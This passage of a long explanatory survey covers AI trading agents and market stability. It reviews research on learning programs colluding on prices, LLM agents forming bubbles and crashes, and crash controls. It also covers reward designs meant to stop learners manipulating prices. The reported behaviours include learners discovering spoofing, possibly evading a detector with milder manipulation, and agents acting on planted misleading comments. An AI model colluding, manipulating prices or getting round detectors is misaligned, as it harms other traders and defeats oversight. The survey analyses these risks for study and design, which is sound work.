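Yang also questions whether the programs converge to a single equilibrium, as economic theory usually assumes they would. He suspects that different runs settle on different strategies, and that the distribution of those strategies is stable. He suggests running 2,000, 3,000 or even 10,000 simulations to see whether the distribution stays the same. The study already provides part of the answer, since it reports the range of profits across its 1,000 runs and the share of runs that ended in each kind of collusion. Nearly all runs ended with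 price triggers at low noise and with biased learning at high noise. At noise levels in between, the outcome varied from run to run, so a regulator who tested a program only once could easily get the wrong impression.

His last doubt is whether programs that behave as economic theory predicts have really "learned" its principles. The answer may not matter much for the price trigger, because the programs' punishments make cheating unprofitable even though the programs don't understand punishment.

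Yang finds some reassurance in the results too, because if learning programs behave much as existing theory predicts, policies based on that theory should still largely work. He also points to his own simulations of currency attacks, in which the same preference for safe choices made Q-learners less likely to set off a crisis.

### Prices of goods and rents

This line of research began with product pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them. Collusion is easier in this setting than in a financial market because each seller can see its rivals' prices directly and nobody has private information.

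Programs built on language models may need much less training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had such programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Dou and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that links pricing software to higher prices. No comparable evidence exists for traders because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms.

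The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords shared private data through the software and used its recommendations to keep rents high. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement, which needed a court's approval. Under its terms, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, could train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old, and would accept a court-appointed monitor.

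The case provides little evidence about whether programs learn to collude by themselves. According to the government, the landlords knew they were giving their data to a company that also advised their competitors, so prosecutors could point to contracts and shared data. If two trading programs had learned a price trigger, the only evidence would be their orders.

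## Are markets full of similar AI traders less stable?

Trading programs can also move together without punishing or even detecting each other. If thousands of investors hand their accounts to agents that are built on the same few language models and read the same news, those agents may all sell within minutes of each other. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that the American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts handed to agents by September 2026. A few months earlier, the Bank of England had warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and Democrats on a US House committee had asked the SEC about "herding behavior" among such agents.

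Similar traders could also make a market steadier. If they all know what an asset is worth, they will buy when it is too cheap and sell when it is too expensive. Several research groups tested this in 2026, almost entirely in simulated markets, and the results depended heavily on what the traders had in common.

### Do language models keep prices near fundamental value?

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a laboratory experiment from 2008 with language models in place of people. Six participants forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5 percent, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. The participants don't trade. A formula turns their forecasts into a price:

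price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, but if everyone forecasts 500, the price is 479, so a very high forecast nearly comes true. Participants earn more when their forecasts are closer to the price. They don't know the formula for the price, and they learn that they can't forecast above 1,000 only if they try.

The researchers first filled each market with six copies of the same model, and tested 15 models. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. These are some of the results:

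| Participants | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 100% | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 |
| People, in the 2008 experiment | 83% | 790 |

At its peak, the price in the OLMO market exceeded the asset's fundamental value by 14.9 times that value. That figure mostly reflects the 1,000 limit on forecasts, which kept the price from going above 955. Without the limit, the bubbles might have grown much larger.

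Bubbles mostly came from models of middling ability, which could project an accelerating trend but didn't anchor their forecasts to what the asset was worth. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when its reasoning was turned off. The strongest models forecast 60 or very close to it.

That is less reassuring than it looks, because the instructions supplied both numbers needed to calculate the fundamental value, whereas a trader in a real share has to guess its future dividends. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash also recognized the 2008 experiment when the researchers asked about it.

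The same models behaved differently when they were mixed together. Saxena and colleagues built a market from six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles in markets of their own copies. Bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. The two models that had kept forecasting 60 among their own copies must have changed their forecasts, because the price rose past about 660, the highest it could have gone otherwise.

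The researchers then put one strong model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash began by forecasting 60, but this earned it less than it could have, so it started to forecast what the others would forecast, as in Keynes's newspaper competition. It averaged 536 points a period, while the Qwen copies averaged 388. The bubbles also became sharper, losing half their height in 5.9 periods, compared with 8.6 when all six participants were Qwen. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, earned only 320 points and slowed the bubbles' growth.

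A market of copies of one model can be perfectly stable or reliably unstable, depending on the model. Mixing different models didn't make the market safe, and it made the outcome harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues tested only one market of six different models, so it's unclear how often mixing has this effect.

### Changing the traders' instructions

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) let language models place their own orders. Twenty agents, each starting with 100 units of cash and four shares, traded for 20 rounds. The experimenters promised to buy back every share for 14 at the end and told the agents in the instructions that a share was worth 14 throughout.

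Some models still overpaid. Prices in GPT-4o Mini's market typically differed from the fundamental value by about 10, and those in Llama 3.1 70B's market by slightly more. With the newer Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was about 0.2, so one update to a model can change the behaviour of a whole market. Many of the models in the study are now old, and these numbers may not apply to current ones.

The more useful part of the study is what happened when the researchers gave every agent an extra instruction. They wrote prompts to strengthen or weaken 20 habits of thought that economists have linked to bubbles. They don't label the units of their results, but the numbers appear to be average prices:

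| Extra instruction to every agent | Average price |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.96 |
| Believe that a new era has begun | 22.53 |
| Chase price trends | 22.28 |
| Don't project recent prices forward | 14.73 |
| Be more averse to losses | 14.09 |

Without an extra instruction, the average price was about 3 above the fundamental value. The worst prompt nearly tripled that gap, and the best prompt for suppressing a bias cut it by three quarters. An instruction to be more averse to losses reduced the gap even further, although the researchers had classed it as strengthening a bias.

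Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails" in the prompts of commercial trading agents. This is inexpensive and would be easy to test. But the prompts worked in a market where everyone had the correct value in writing, and a regulator usually doesn't know what a share is worth. An instruction to trust a valuation depends on that valuation being accurate, and if every agent gets the same instruction, an inaccurate valuation will make them all wrong at the same time.

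### Too patient to trade

Markets can also fail without bubbles. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith in which traders can't speculate. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade a good. Each buyer knows only the most they can pay, and each seller knows only the least they can accept. If the market works well, it settles on six trades per round at about $2.00.

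Prices among Smith's human traders quickly approached $2.00. By the fifth round, they typically differed from it by 7 cents, compared with 23 cents for GPT-5.4 mini, 31 cents for GPT-5.4 and 56 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's traders also captured only 67 percent of the available gains from trade in that round, because many mutually beneficial trades never happened.

The agents improved their offers by a cent at a time to give away as little as possible. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Each round ended after 300 turns, so agents that waited often ran out of time. More turns might have produced more trades, but prices in a slow market are still less reliable in the meantime.

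Similarity among the traders probably caused some of the harm here. A patient trader does well when others are in a hurry, but each of these markets consisted of copies of one model, and almost none of the GPT-5.4 traders were in a hurry. The result also complicates research on collusion, because a price away from the competitive level may result from bad bargaining instead.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

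A large group of traders can be more accurate than any of its members because their mistakes partly cancel. This works only if the mistakes are different. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, start from the standard formula for the variance of the average mistake:

variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Here N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's mistakes and ρ is the correlation between any two traders' mistakes. Only the first term shrinks as traders join. If σ² is 1 and the mistakes are uncorrelated, the variance of the average mistake across a thousand traders is 0.001. If the correlation is one half, it is just over 0.5, and adding another million traders would barely lower it.

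To estimate the correlation, the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They subtracted the part of each model's trades explained by a linear response to the gap between price and value, then compared the remainders. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. The remainders were more alike for pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying models from several suppliers may provide less variety than it seems to.

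This evidence is weaker than the formula. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent, and the statistical test probably overstates how certain the result is. The researchers also averaged five answers per model before comparing them, which removes randomness that real traders would have. The leftover behaviour isn't all error either, because the scenarios included price trends and analysts' views, and two good models might sensibly respond to those in the same way.

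Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which the fundamental value jumps from 100 to 120 and later falls to 90. The more random traders they replaced with copies of one language model, the closer the price stayed to the value. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the smallest gap because it traded most aggressively when the price differed from the value.

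The result reversed when every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The average gap then grew with the number of language-model traders, reaching five to seven times the gap in the market of random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for all three models when the commentary was mixed and ordinary.

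These two experiments show that a shared source of information can help or harm a market, but they don't isolate the effect of similarity. Any trader who knew roughly what the asset was worth would have beaten the random traders in the first experiment. In the second, the comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, and six quite different models might have obeyed just as readily. A better test would compare copies of one model with equally accurate traders who make different mistakes.

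The market experiments don't establish the title's claim either. Better models were more alike in the 64 scenarios, but the experiments didn't show that markets became riskier as the models in them improved. Each market experiment included only three models, with three to five runs per setting.

### How many agents does it take to cause a crash?

Wang and Saxena looked for the number of agents at which a shared reaction becomes a crash. They first gave three models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold in every case, and GPT-5.6-luna sold in 77 percent of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

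The researchers then simulated one hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, on its own schedule. It sold with the probabilities the researchers had just measured. Other traders, who knew the share's value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. A fall of 5 percent or more counted as a crash.

The fake report caused a crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150, 92 percent with 200, and 100 percent with 300.

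Most of this follows from simple arithmetic. If nearly all of 200 agents sell within four minutes, they sell about 230 shares a second. The value traders absorb that many when the price is about $3 too low. With 400 agents, the price has to be about $6 too low, which is already a crash. The rest comes from assuming that each order moves the price more in a volatile market, up to five times as much. A 300-share sale can then lower the price by as much as 60 cents instead of 12. When the researchers removed that assumption, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did.

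The threshold therefore depends on how many value traders the researchers put in the market. They describe their market as roughly like that for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough, which is about 1 percent of Robinhood's reported total. But the 1,500 customers using those agents would each need to hold $30,000 of the same share, and their agents would all have to react like one of these models.

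The most informative results come from making the agents less alike. The table gives the share of runs with a crash after the fake report:

| Version of the market | 200 agents | 400 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All DeepSeek, deciding every four minutes | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five kinds of investor, such as savers and day traders | 4% | 100% |
| Report reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
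| Each agent decides every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models barely helped, because all three models sold on the report. Varying the agents' speed helped much more because it spread out the sales, but 600 agents with varied speeds still crashed the market in 97 percent of runs. A regulator who counted the different models in use would miss this, because stability depends on whether the agents react to a particular event in the same way and at the same time.

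A cautious model shared by many traders can also protect a market. Wang and Saxena replayed real hoaxes, including a 2013 message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account about explosions at the White House. Luna nearly always held its shares and usually replied that the news needed confirmation, so a market full of Luna agents didn't react. Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases when the message named Barack Obama, often because it recognized the hoax, but in 96 percent when "the President" replaced his name. Its apparent caution came mostly from memory, so it wouldn't help against a new hoax.

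The agents could also worsen a crash that somebody else had started. In one test, a large sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent when there were no agents in the market. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3 percent, because DeepSeek tended to sell when the price was falling and its holding had already lost money. The portfolio insurers of 1987 also sold into falling prices, but they were following a formula that required it, and nobody had told DeepSeek to do so. When the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell 35.9 percent.

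### A formula for the danger

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to capture the danger of similar traders in one number, which they call the systemic risk coupling:

r = φρβ / λ′.

Here φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ is how closely their signals match, and λ′ is price impact. The feedback strength β is how much the asset's fundamental value changes for each dollar of mispricing. A falling share price might, for example, reduce a company's value by making it harder for the company to borrow. If β is 0.28 and the price is $10 too low, the fundamental value drops by $2.80 in the next period.

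The coupling feeds into a multiplier for mispricing in the worst events, 1/(1 − r), which has the same form as the sum for the portfolio insurers. Doubling r more than doubles the added mispricing. An extreme error becomes 25 percent larger if r is 0.2 and 67 percent larger if r is 0.4.

Meng and Chen give a second reason for the damage to grow faster than adoption. In their model, price impact falls as more traders use similar AI, because the market maker can partly predict their orders. Since λ′ is in the denominator, r then rises faster than adoption.

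This second step looks wrong, or at least needs a better defence. Meng and Chen say that falling λ erodes market depth, but they define λ as the inverse of depth. On that definition, a fall in λ makes the market deeper, and a shared mistake should move the price less per share traded. This would put λ′ at the top of the fraction, which makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρβ is 0.4 and price impact starts at 1.

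| Adoption | Price impact | Extra damage if impact stays at 1 | If r is divided by impact | If r is multiplied by impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 25% | 29% | 22% |
| 100% | 0.71 | 67% | 130% | 39% |

The fourth column follows Meng and Chen. In the last column, the damage grows roughly in line with adoption. Traders do place bigger orders when price impact is low, but in Kyle's basic model, a trader who faces half the impact trades exactly twice as much, so the two effects cancel and the middle column applies. The multiplier would still grow faster than adoption there, but only because it has the form 1/(1 − r), and Meng and Chen accept that any feedback model can produce that form.

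The result also assumes that traders' orders and the market maker's prices follow linear rules, which the formulas for price impact require, and that prices feed back into fundamental value. If β is zero, r is zero and the multiplier is 1, however similar the traders are. Their shared mistakes still make prices more volatile, but they don't amplify each other. Meng and Chen derive how these ingredients combine, but the derivation doesn't establish how strong each one is in a real market.

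They estimate adoption at 0.70, signal correlation at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28, and conclude that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. If the three estimates, which multiply to about 0.12, are right, an 18 percent increase requires a price impact of about 0.78 in the model's units, and a 54 percent increase requires about 0.34. The answer therefore depends heavily on the least convincing part of the formula. The estimate of β comes from how long prices stay away from fundamental value, but prices can also stay wrong, without affecting fundamentals, because nobody has enough money to correct them.

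Meng and Chen offer some evidence from real markets, using quarterly filings by 10,957 American investment managers. If AI users share their mistakes, their returns should stay close together in a crisis. If borrowing is the main problem, returns should spread out as some funds are forced to sell before others. The spread between AI users' returns was about the same in stressed and calm quarters (a ratio of 1.08), while for other managers it was 41 percent wider under stress. This is consistent with shared mistakes, but the data cover few crises, and AI users might have borrowed less. The quantitative funds' losses in August 2007 remain better evidence that similar strategies can be dangerous.

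### Which controls worked

Wang and Saxena also tested ways of preventing the crashes in their simulation. One control freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall in price. Another stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent. A third requires a second source before an agent acts on news. They compared these with limit up-limit down, the trading pause already used on American exchanges. The table gives the average fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

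| Control | Fake report | Moderate sale by others | Large sale by others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Existing exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Second source for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Loss limit that stops trading | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Freeze on new orders | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The exchange pause never started after the fake report because the agents' sales arrived slowly enough to lower the five-minute average that sets the pause's price band. The freeze worked better because it reacted to a fall within one minute, without waiting for a language model to respond.

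Requiring a second source solved only the fake report problem, and it has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs. The requirement also would not have helped in Ross and colleagues' market, where eight comments agreed.

The most surprising failure was the stop-loss, an order investors use to protect themselves by automatically selling a holding once it has lost a certain amount. The researchers set it at 3 percent, the same threshold as the loss limit, which protects the market by making agents stop trading rather than sell. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first automatic sales lowered the price, which pushed other agents past a 3 percent loss and triggered more sales, much like the crypto liquidations of October 2025.

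Wang and Saxena cut the share's real value by 8 percent to test whether stopping traps investors when bad news is true. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. An individual investor might still prefer an agent without a freeze, since it could sell while everyone else's agents were waiting.

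The freeze sometimes interrupts trading on ordinary days, because the agents' own trades trigger it. In calm conditions, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. The simulated agents also had no warning of a freeze. Agents that did might rush to sell first, as traders in China seem to have done in January 2016.

American brokers must already block orders above preset limits, and European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their orders at once. But Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published designs for language-model traders and found that none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. A firm that used one of these designs would have to add those limits itself.

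The controls can undo only the harm that the agents add. With half as many value traders in the simulation, the large sale lowered the price by 18.4 percent without any agents and by 31.6 percent with 400 agents. The freeze and the loss limit reduced the fall to within about one percentage point of 18.4 percent. That is still twice the fall in the original market, because neither control adds buyers.

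## How should a financial objective be written?

The freeze and the loss limit in Wang and Saxena's simulation restricted what the agents could do but did not change their goals. A designer can also change the goals. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but they have tried most of them only on paper or in simulation, and a capable learner could in principle get around all of them.

### Valuing a holding at what it would fetch

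The fund with a million shares recorded a gain because it valued every share at the last price. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, would value a holding at what the fund could expect from selling all of it at a steady pace. Under the square-root formula the price keeps falling as the sale goes on, and the average discount is two thirds of the final one:

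value = p₀Q(1 − ⅔I(Q)).

Here p₀ is the market price, Q is the number of shares held and I(Q) is the square-root impact of selling them all.

Suppose the fund would get $9.50 a share if it sold all its shares, whether or not it made the extra purchase. Its million shares are worth $9,500,000 before the purchase. Afterwards it has 1,020,000 shares worth $9,690,000, but it has spent $202,000. Valued this way, the purchase produces a loss of $12,000 instead of the marked gain of $202,000.

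The discount works only if the fund's own buying hasn't raised the price in the formula. A 5 percent discount turns the pre-purchase price of $10.00 into $9.50. If the designer uses the latest price instead, the purchase raises p₀ to $10.20, the formula gives about $9.68 a share, and the fund shows a gain of about $177,000. Because the discount corrects for the size of the holding but not for the price increase the fund caused, the designer also needs a starting price from before the fund traded, or an average price over a period long enough that moving the average would be expensive.

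Caccioli and his co-authors were mainly worried about borrowing. If a fund owns λ dollars of assets for each dollar of its own money, selling everything repays its debts only if the average discount is smaller than 1/λ. This means that λI must be less than 3/2, where I is the fraction by which the full sale would move the price. With nine dollars of assets per dollar of capital, the fund is insolvent if selling out would move the price by more than about 17 percent. Marking to market hides this danger because the fund's own purchases raise the price, so the fund looks less indebted as its position grows. The paper roughly estimates the critical λ at 100 for S&P 500 futures, 25 for Microsoft shares and 11 for shares in Club Med, a small French company, assuming a position of one day's trading volume in the futures and ten days' volume in the shares.

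The formula can also amplify a shock. If a fund measures volatility and volume over the last few days, a shock increases the discount, and selling in response increases it again. Caccioli and colleagues suggest averaging over about six months and leaving out the most recent week. Slow averages are also harder for a learner to distort, though it could still try to raise the measured volume by trading back and forth. Doubling the measured volume would reduce a 5 percent discount to 3.5 percent, adding about $146,000 to the discounted value of a $10 million holding.

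IFRS 13 rules out such a discount in published accounts, but a firm can still apply one when it calculates a program's reward. The discount suits a fund that will have to sell its shares, but is too harsh for a fund that can keep them and collect the dividends.

### Marking along the way

Some current designs already do part of this. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program must close out any holding above a limit at the end of the session, using an order that fills at successively worse prices in the order book, and its score includes the cash from that order. During the session, the reward uses the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, so the program gets feedback earlier.

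Interim marks do no harm if they cancel. Suppose the fund's reward is its change in marked wealth, and the fund later sells everything at $9.50. Its reward is $202,000 on the first day, when it makes the purchase, and −$714,000 on the last, when it sells, for a total of −$512,000. Without the purchase the total would be −$500,000, so the purchase again loses the fund $12,000, whatever the marks were in between.

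Discounting can undo this. If later rewards lose 1 percent of their weight per step and the sale comes twenty steps after the purchase, the purchase improves the score by about $27,000. The standard correction multiplies each new mark by the discount factor before subtracting the old one. The 2026 design has another gap. It uses the midpoint to value whatever the program still holds after the final order, and the program's own orders might move the midpoint.

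Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the reward for price rises on shares the program already holds:

reward = profit − max(0, η × holding × price change).

With η at 1, such gains are ignored and losses count in full. The fund's purchase would earn about $2,000 instead of $202,000, and any later fall in the price would reduce that. But a share that rises by a dollar and then falls back also counts as a one-dollar loss. That may be fine for a market maker, which shouldn't be holding much stock, but a pension fund couldn't use it.

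*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards in a simulator over 150 test sessions. One was a dampened reward, meant to discourage speculation and make learning more stable. It came second for profit but controlled inventory poorly. A reward based on profit alone did much worse on both counts. Orders in the simulator couldn't move prices, so the dampened reward's good results aren't evidence that it prevents manipulation.

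None of these valuations works against a trader who finishes with no shares, because there are no shares left to value. The round trip that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied ends in cash, and so does a pump-and-dump. Tsaknaki and colleagues also prove that costs exceed the profit once the trades are large enough. The most profitable manipulation therefore has a limited size, which limits the harm but leaves the trader with an incentive to manipulate.

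### Prices the learner can't influence

A more ambitious fix is to exclude the learner's own influence from its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs that can do better by changing the data they will be judged on. In one example, a program drives up the price of an asset it holds by publicly predicting that the price will rise. The paper points out that a program can have such an incentive without responding to it, and that a small change in training can make it respond.

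In one test, a program repeatedly chooses between two actions. One action lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, much as a trader might overpay today to make a holding worth more tomorrow. The researchers trained the program to count only the current round, so it should never have chosen this action, and with ordinary training it didn't. But when an outer program regularly replaced the worst performers in a large group with copies of the best, the programs often learned to choose it.

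A simple Q-learner with no outer program also failed in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its choices, so rounds in which it paid usually followed rounds in which it had already paid. This made paying look better than it was.

A trading firm that gives more money to its most profitable programs runs an outer loop of this kind, so rewarding each program only for immediate results won't reliably stop it from investing in a higher price. In the fund's case it wouldn't help at all, because the marked gain arrives immediately.

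Krueger and his co-authors propose moving programs between copies of the environment, so that a different program collects the benefit of each investment. This worked in the simple tests but not in their simulated news recommender. It would also be awkward in finance, because there is only one market in Cisco shares.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive directly. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and one of their examples is the market price of an asset. The program's score treats the delicate part as if it had developed the way it would have under some default action. For a trader whose default is not to trade, the score could be

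cash actually paid and received + holding × the price without the learner's trades.

If the price would otherwise have stayed at $10.00, the fund's purchase now scores −$2,000, exactly the amount it overpaid.

The objective should leave out the benefit of moving the price but include the cost, so it must count the cash actually paid or received. If the designer used the no-trade price for cash too, the score would treat trading as free. In the position-size example with k = 1 and c = 2, a learner that ignored its own impact would buy 3 units and actually score 0, while one that counted it would score 4.5.

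An objective based on real cash would again reward a pump-and-dump, though, because a program that sells at the top does receive the money. A stricter rule would credit each sale at the lower of the actual price and the no-trade price, and charge each purchase at the higher of the two. In the example of four small purchases and one large sale, this rule turns a profit of 4 cents into a loss of 8 cents.

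Nobody can observe what the price would have been if the program had not traded, so it has to be estimated. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify effects that depend on such a hypothetical without further assumptions. They suggest simulating a trusted default policy, predicting how the delicate state (here, the price) usually develops, or freezing it at its present value. Freezing is the easiest option to implement, but also the easiest to exploit. If each day's score uses the previous day's closing price, a program that optimizes over several days can push the price up today to raise its score tomorrow. To prevent this, the estimate has to exclude the effects of everything the program has done since it began trading.

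Removing an incentive doesn't remove side effects either. In the paper's recommender simulation, the new objective slowed the drift in users' tastes, but tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its score. A program whose score values its contracts at the no-trade benchmark therefore can't intend, in this sense, to move the actual benchmark, though its orders might still move it.

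### Limits and penalties

A designer can also keep the original score and forbid some ways of raising it, for example by limiting the size of the position, the number of trades per minute or the price the system will accept. The seller in May 2010 had no price limit, and its limit on pace rose with trading volume, which its own sales helped to increase. A fixed pace of 990 contracts a minute, the figure from the earlier example in which nobody resells, would have prevented this feedback. Selling 75,000 contracts would then have taken about 76 minutes, and the seller would have been exposed to any fall in price during that time.

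A position limit does not remove the incentive to distort prices. If a learner's score keeps rising with its position, it will trade up to the limit, so whoever sets the limit is deciding how much distortion to accept. A firm could also divide a position among several programs, each within its own limit.

Penalties can target patterns that are hard to describe in a rule. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, first wrote a spoofing program and ran it in a simulated market with about a thousand other traders. He then trained a detector to recognize its sequences of orders and cancellations. The detector reads a trader's last 20 actions and gives a number Θ between 0 and 1. When a Q-learner closes a profitable position, its reward becomes

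reward × (1 − Θ).

He also tried using the detector to make suspicious actions less likely before the program chose one. These are the average daily results, in dollars:

| Q-learner | Its profit | Detector reading | Result for typical order-book traders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unable to place the orders needed for spoofing | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
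| Reward reduced by the detector | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Suspicious actions made less likely | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

The unrestricted learner discovered spoofing by itself, at the expense of fast traders who predict prices from the balance of orders in the book. Byrd concludes that the guided learners stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

I'm not sure the guided learners stopped manipulating the market. They earned about fifty times as much as the learner that couldn't spoof, and the order-book traders, the natural victims of spoofing, lost almost fifty times as much alongside them as alongside that learner. Some of this may be legitimate profit from a wider choice of orders. But the learners may also have found a milder manipulation that the detector, trained on one hand-written spoofer, didn't recognize. Byrd accepts that the method can only prevent what it recognizes.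 A fairer test would run the learners' orders through a second detector trained on different kinds of manipulation, or check whether their resting orders were ever meant to trade.

Scaling the reward could also let a sufficiently profitable manipulation earn more reward than honest trading, because at an average reading of 0.755 a spoofer still keeps about a quarter of its reward. A flat ban on the pattern would avoid this problem, but every false alarm would block a legitimate trade.

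### Benchmarks that cost more to move

The designer of a contract can change the number that determines its payout. In the benchmark example, manipulation was profitable when a trader's contracts covered more shares than the market traded, so one remedy is to base the benchmark on more trading. *Optimal Benchmarks from a Trader's Perspective* (Mitra, 2019) describes how the main daily currency benchmark's window was lengthened from one minute to five in 2015, after traders had colluded to move the benchmark. If a longer window brings in five times as many shares, the trader with contracts on 5,000 shares only breaks even, paying $10 to gain $10, but manipulation is profitable again with contracts on 10,000 shares.

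A benchmark that resists manipulation can be harder for honest traders to match. In Mitra's simplest model, which has two trading periods, an honest trader can match a benchmark with fixed weights exactly by splitting her order the same way. But a manipulator can target the period whose weight is large compared with its trading volume. Weighting each period by its volume removes that weakness, but then nobody knows the weights until trading ends. Suppose the price is $10.00 in the first period and $10.20 in the second, and a trader splits her order equally. She pays $10.10 on average, but if 80 percent of the volume turns out to come in the first period, the benchmark is $10.04.

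Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, offers a way to measure how vulnerable a benchmark is. A trader's capacity share is the slope of her demand for the underlying asset divided by the slope of the whole market's demand. In his model, a trader with a capacity share of one tenth and contracts on 5,000 units buys about 500 extra units to move the benchmark. When competition is strong, each trader's share is small, because other people readily sell as the price rises and she ends up with a lot of the asset that she doesn't want. (The earlier break-even rule left this cost out, since its trader only overpaid for shares it was going to buy.)

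Zhang estimates from regulators' data on large traders that the biggest participant's capacity share ranges from about a tenth to a third across markets. A ratio of contracts to underlying trading that is safe in one market could therefore be dangerous in another. Zhang's manipulation index combines the largest capacity share with the volumes of contracts and underlying trading. Under some assumptions, the square of the index is roughly the largest share of the benchmark's variance that manipulation could explain.

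Zhang estimates from bidding records for London's gold auction that manipulation would add only 4 to 15 percent to the variance of price changes between auctions, even if bidders held contracts on five to ten times the gold sold there. For the VIX, by contrast, his model predicts that manipulation causes about 22 times as much variance as true changes in volatility do. His alternative formula reduces the manipulation variance by a factor of 140 and keeps 68.8 percent of the VIX's sensitivity to true changes.

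The VIX figure is a prediction about incentives. I doubt the actual distortion is nearly that large, because hedgers would be unlikely to keep using an index that was almost all noise. The law presumably deters some people, so a learning program with no information about the law might come closer to the prediction.

LIBOR, for decades the main reference for interest rates, averaged banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow, so a trader could move it by persuading a colleague to submit a different number. Banks stopped submitting estimates for dollar LIBOR in 2023, and most dollar contracts now use SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from more than a trillion dollars a day of actual overnight loans secured by US government debt.

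SOFR is a volume-weighted median, so one absurdly priced loan moves it no more than a slightly mispriced one of the same size. Anyone who wants to move it has to make a great many real loans at bad prices. But SOFR gives banks much less protection than LIBOR did when their own borrowing gets more expensive. LIBOR rose when lenders became nervous about banks, while SOFR is based on overnight loans against government debt, which carry almost none of that risk.

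Basing a benchmark on trades makes manipulation more expensive and leaves a record of it. A learner with enough contracts can still manipulate the benchmark, as learners in simulation did by trading at a loss.

### Paying for accurate prices

If the trouble is that profit can come from distorting prices, a designer might reward accuracy directly, for example with

reward = −(p − v)²,

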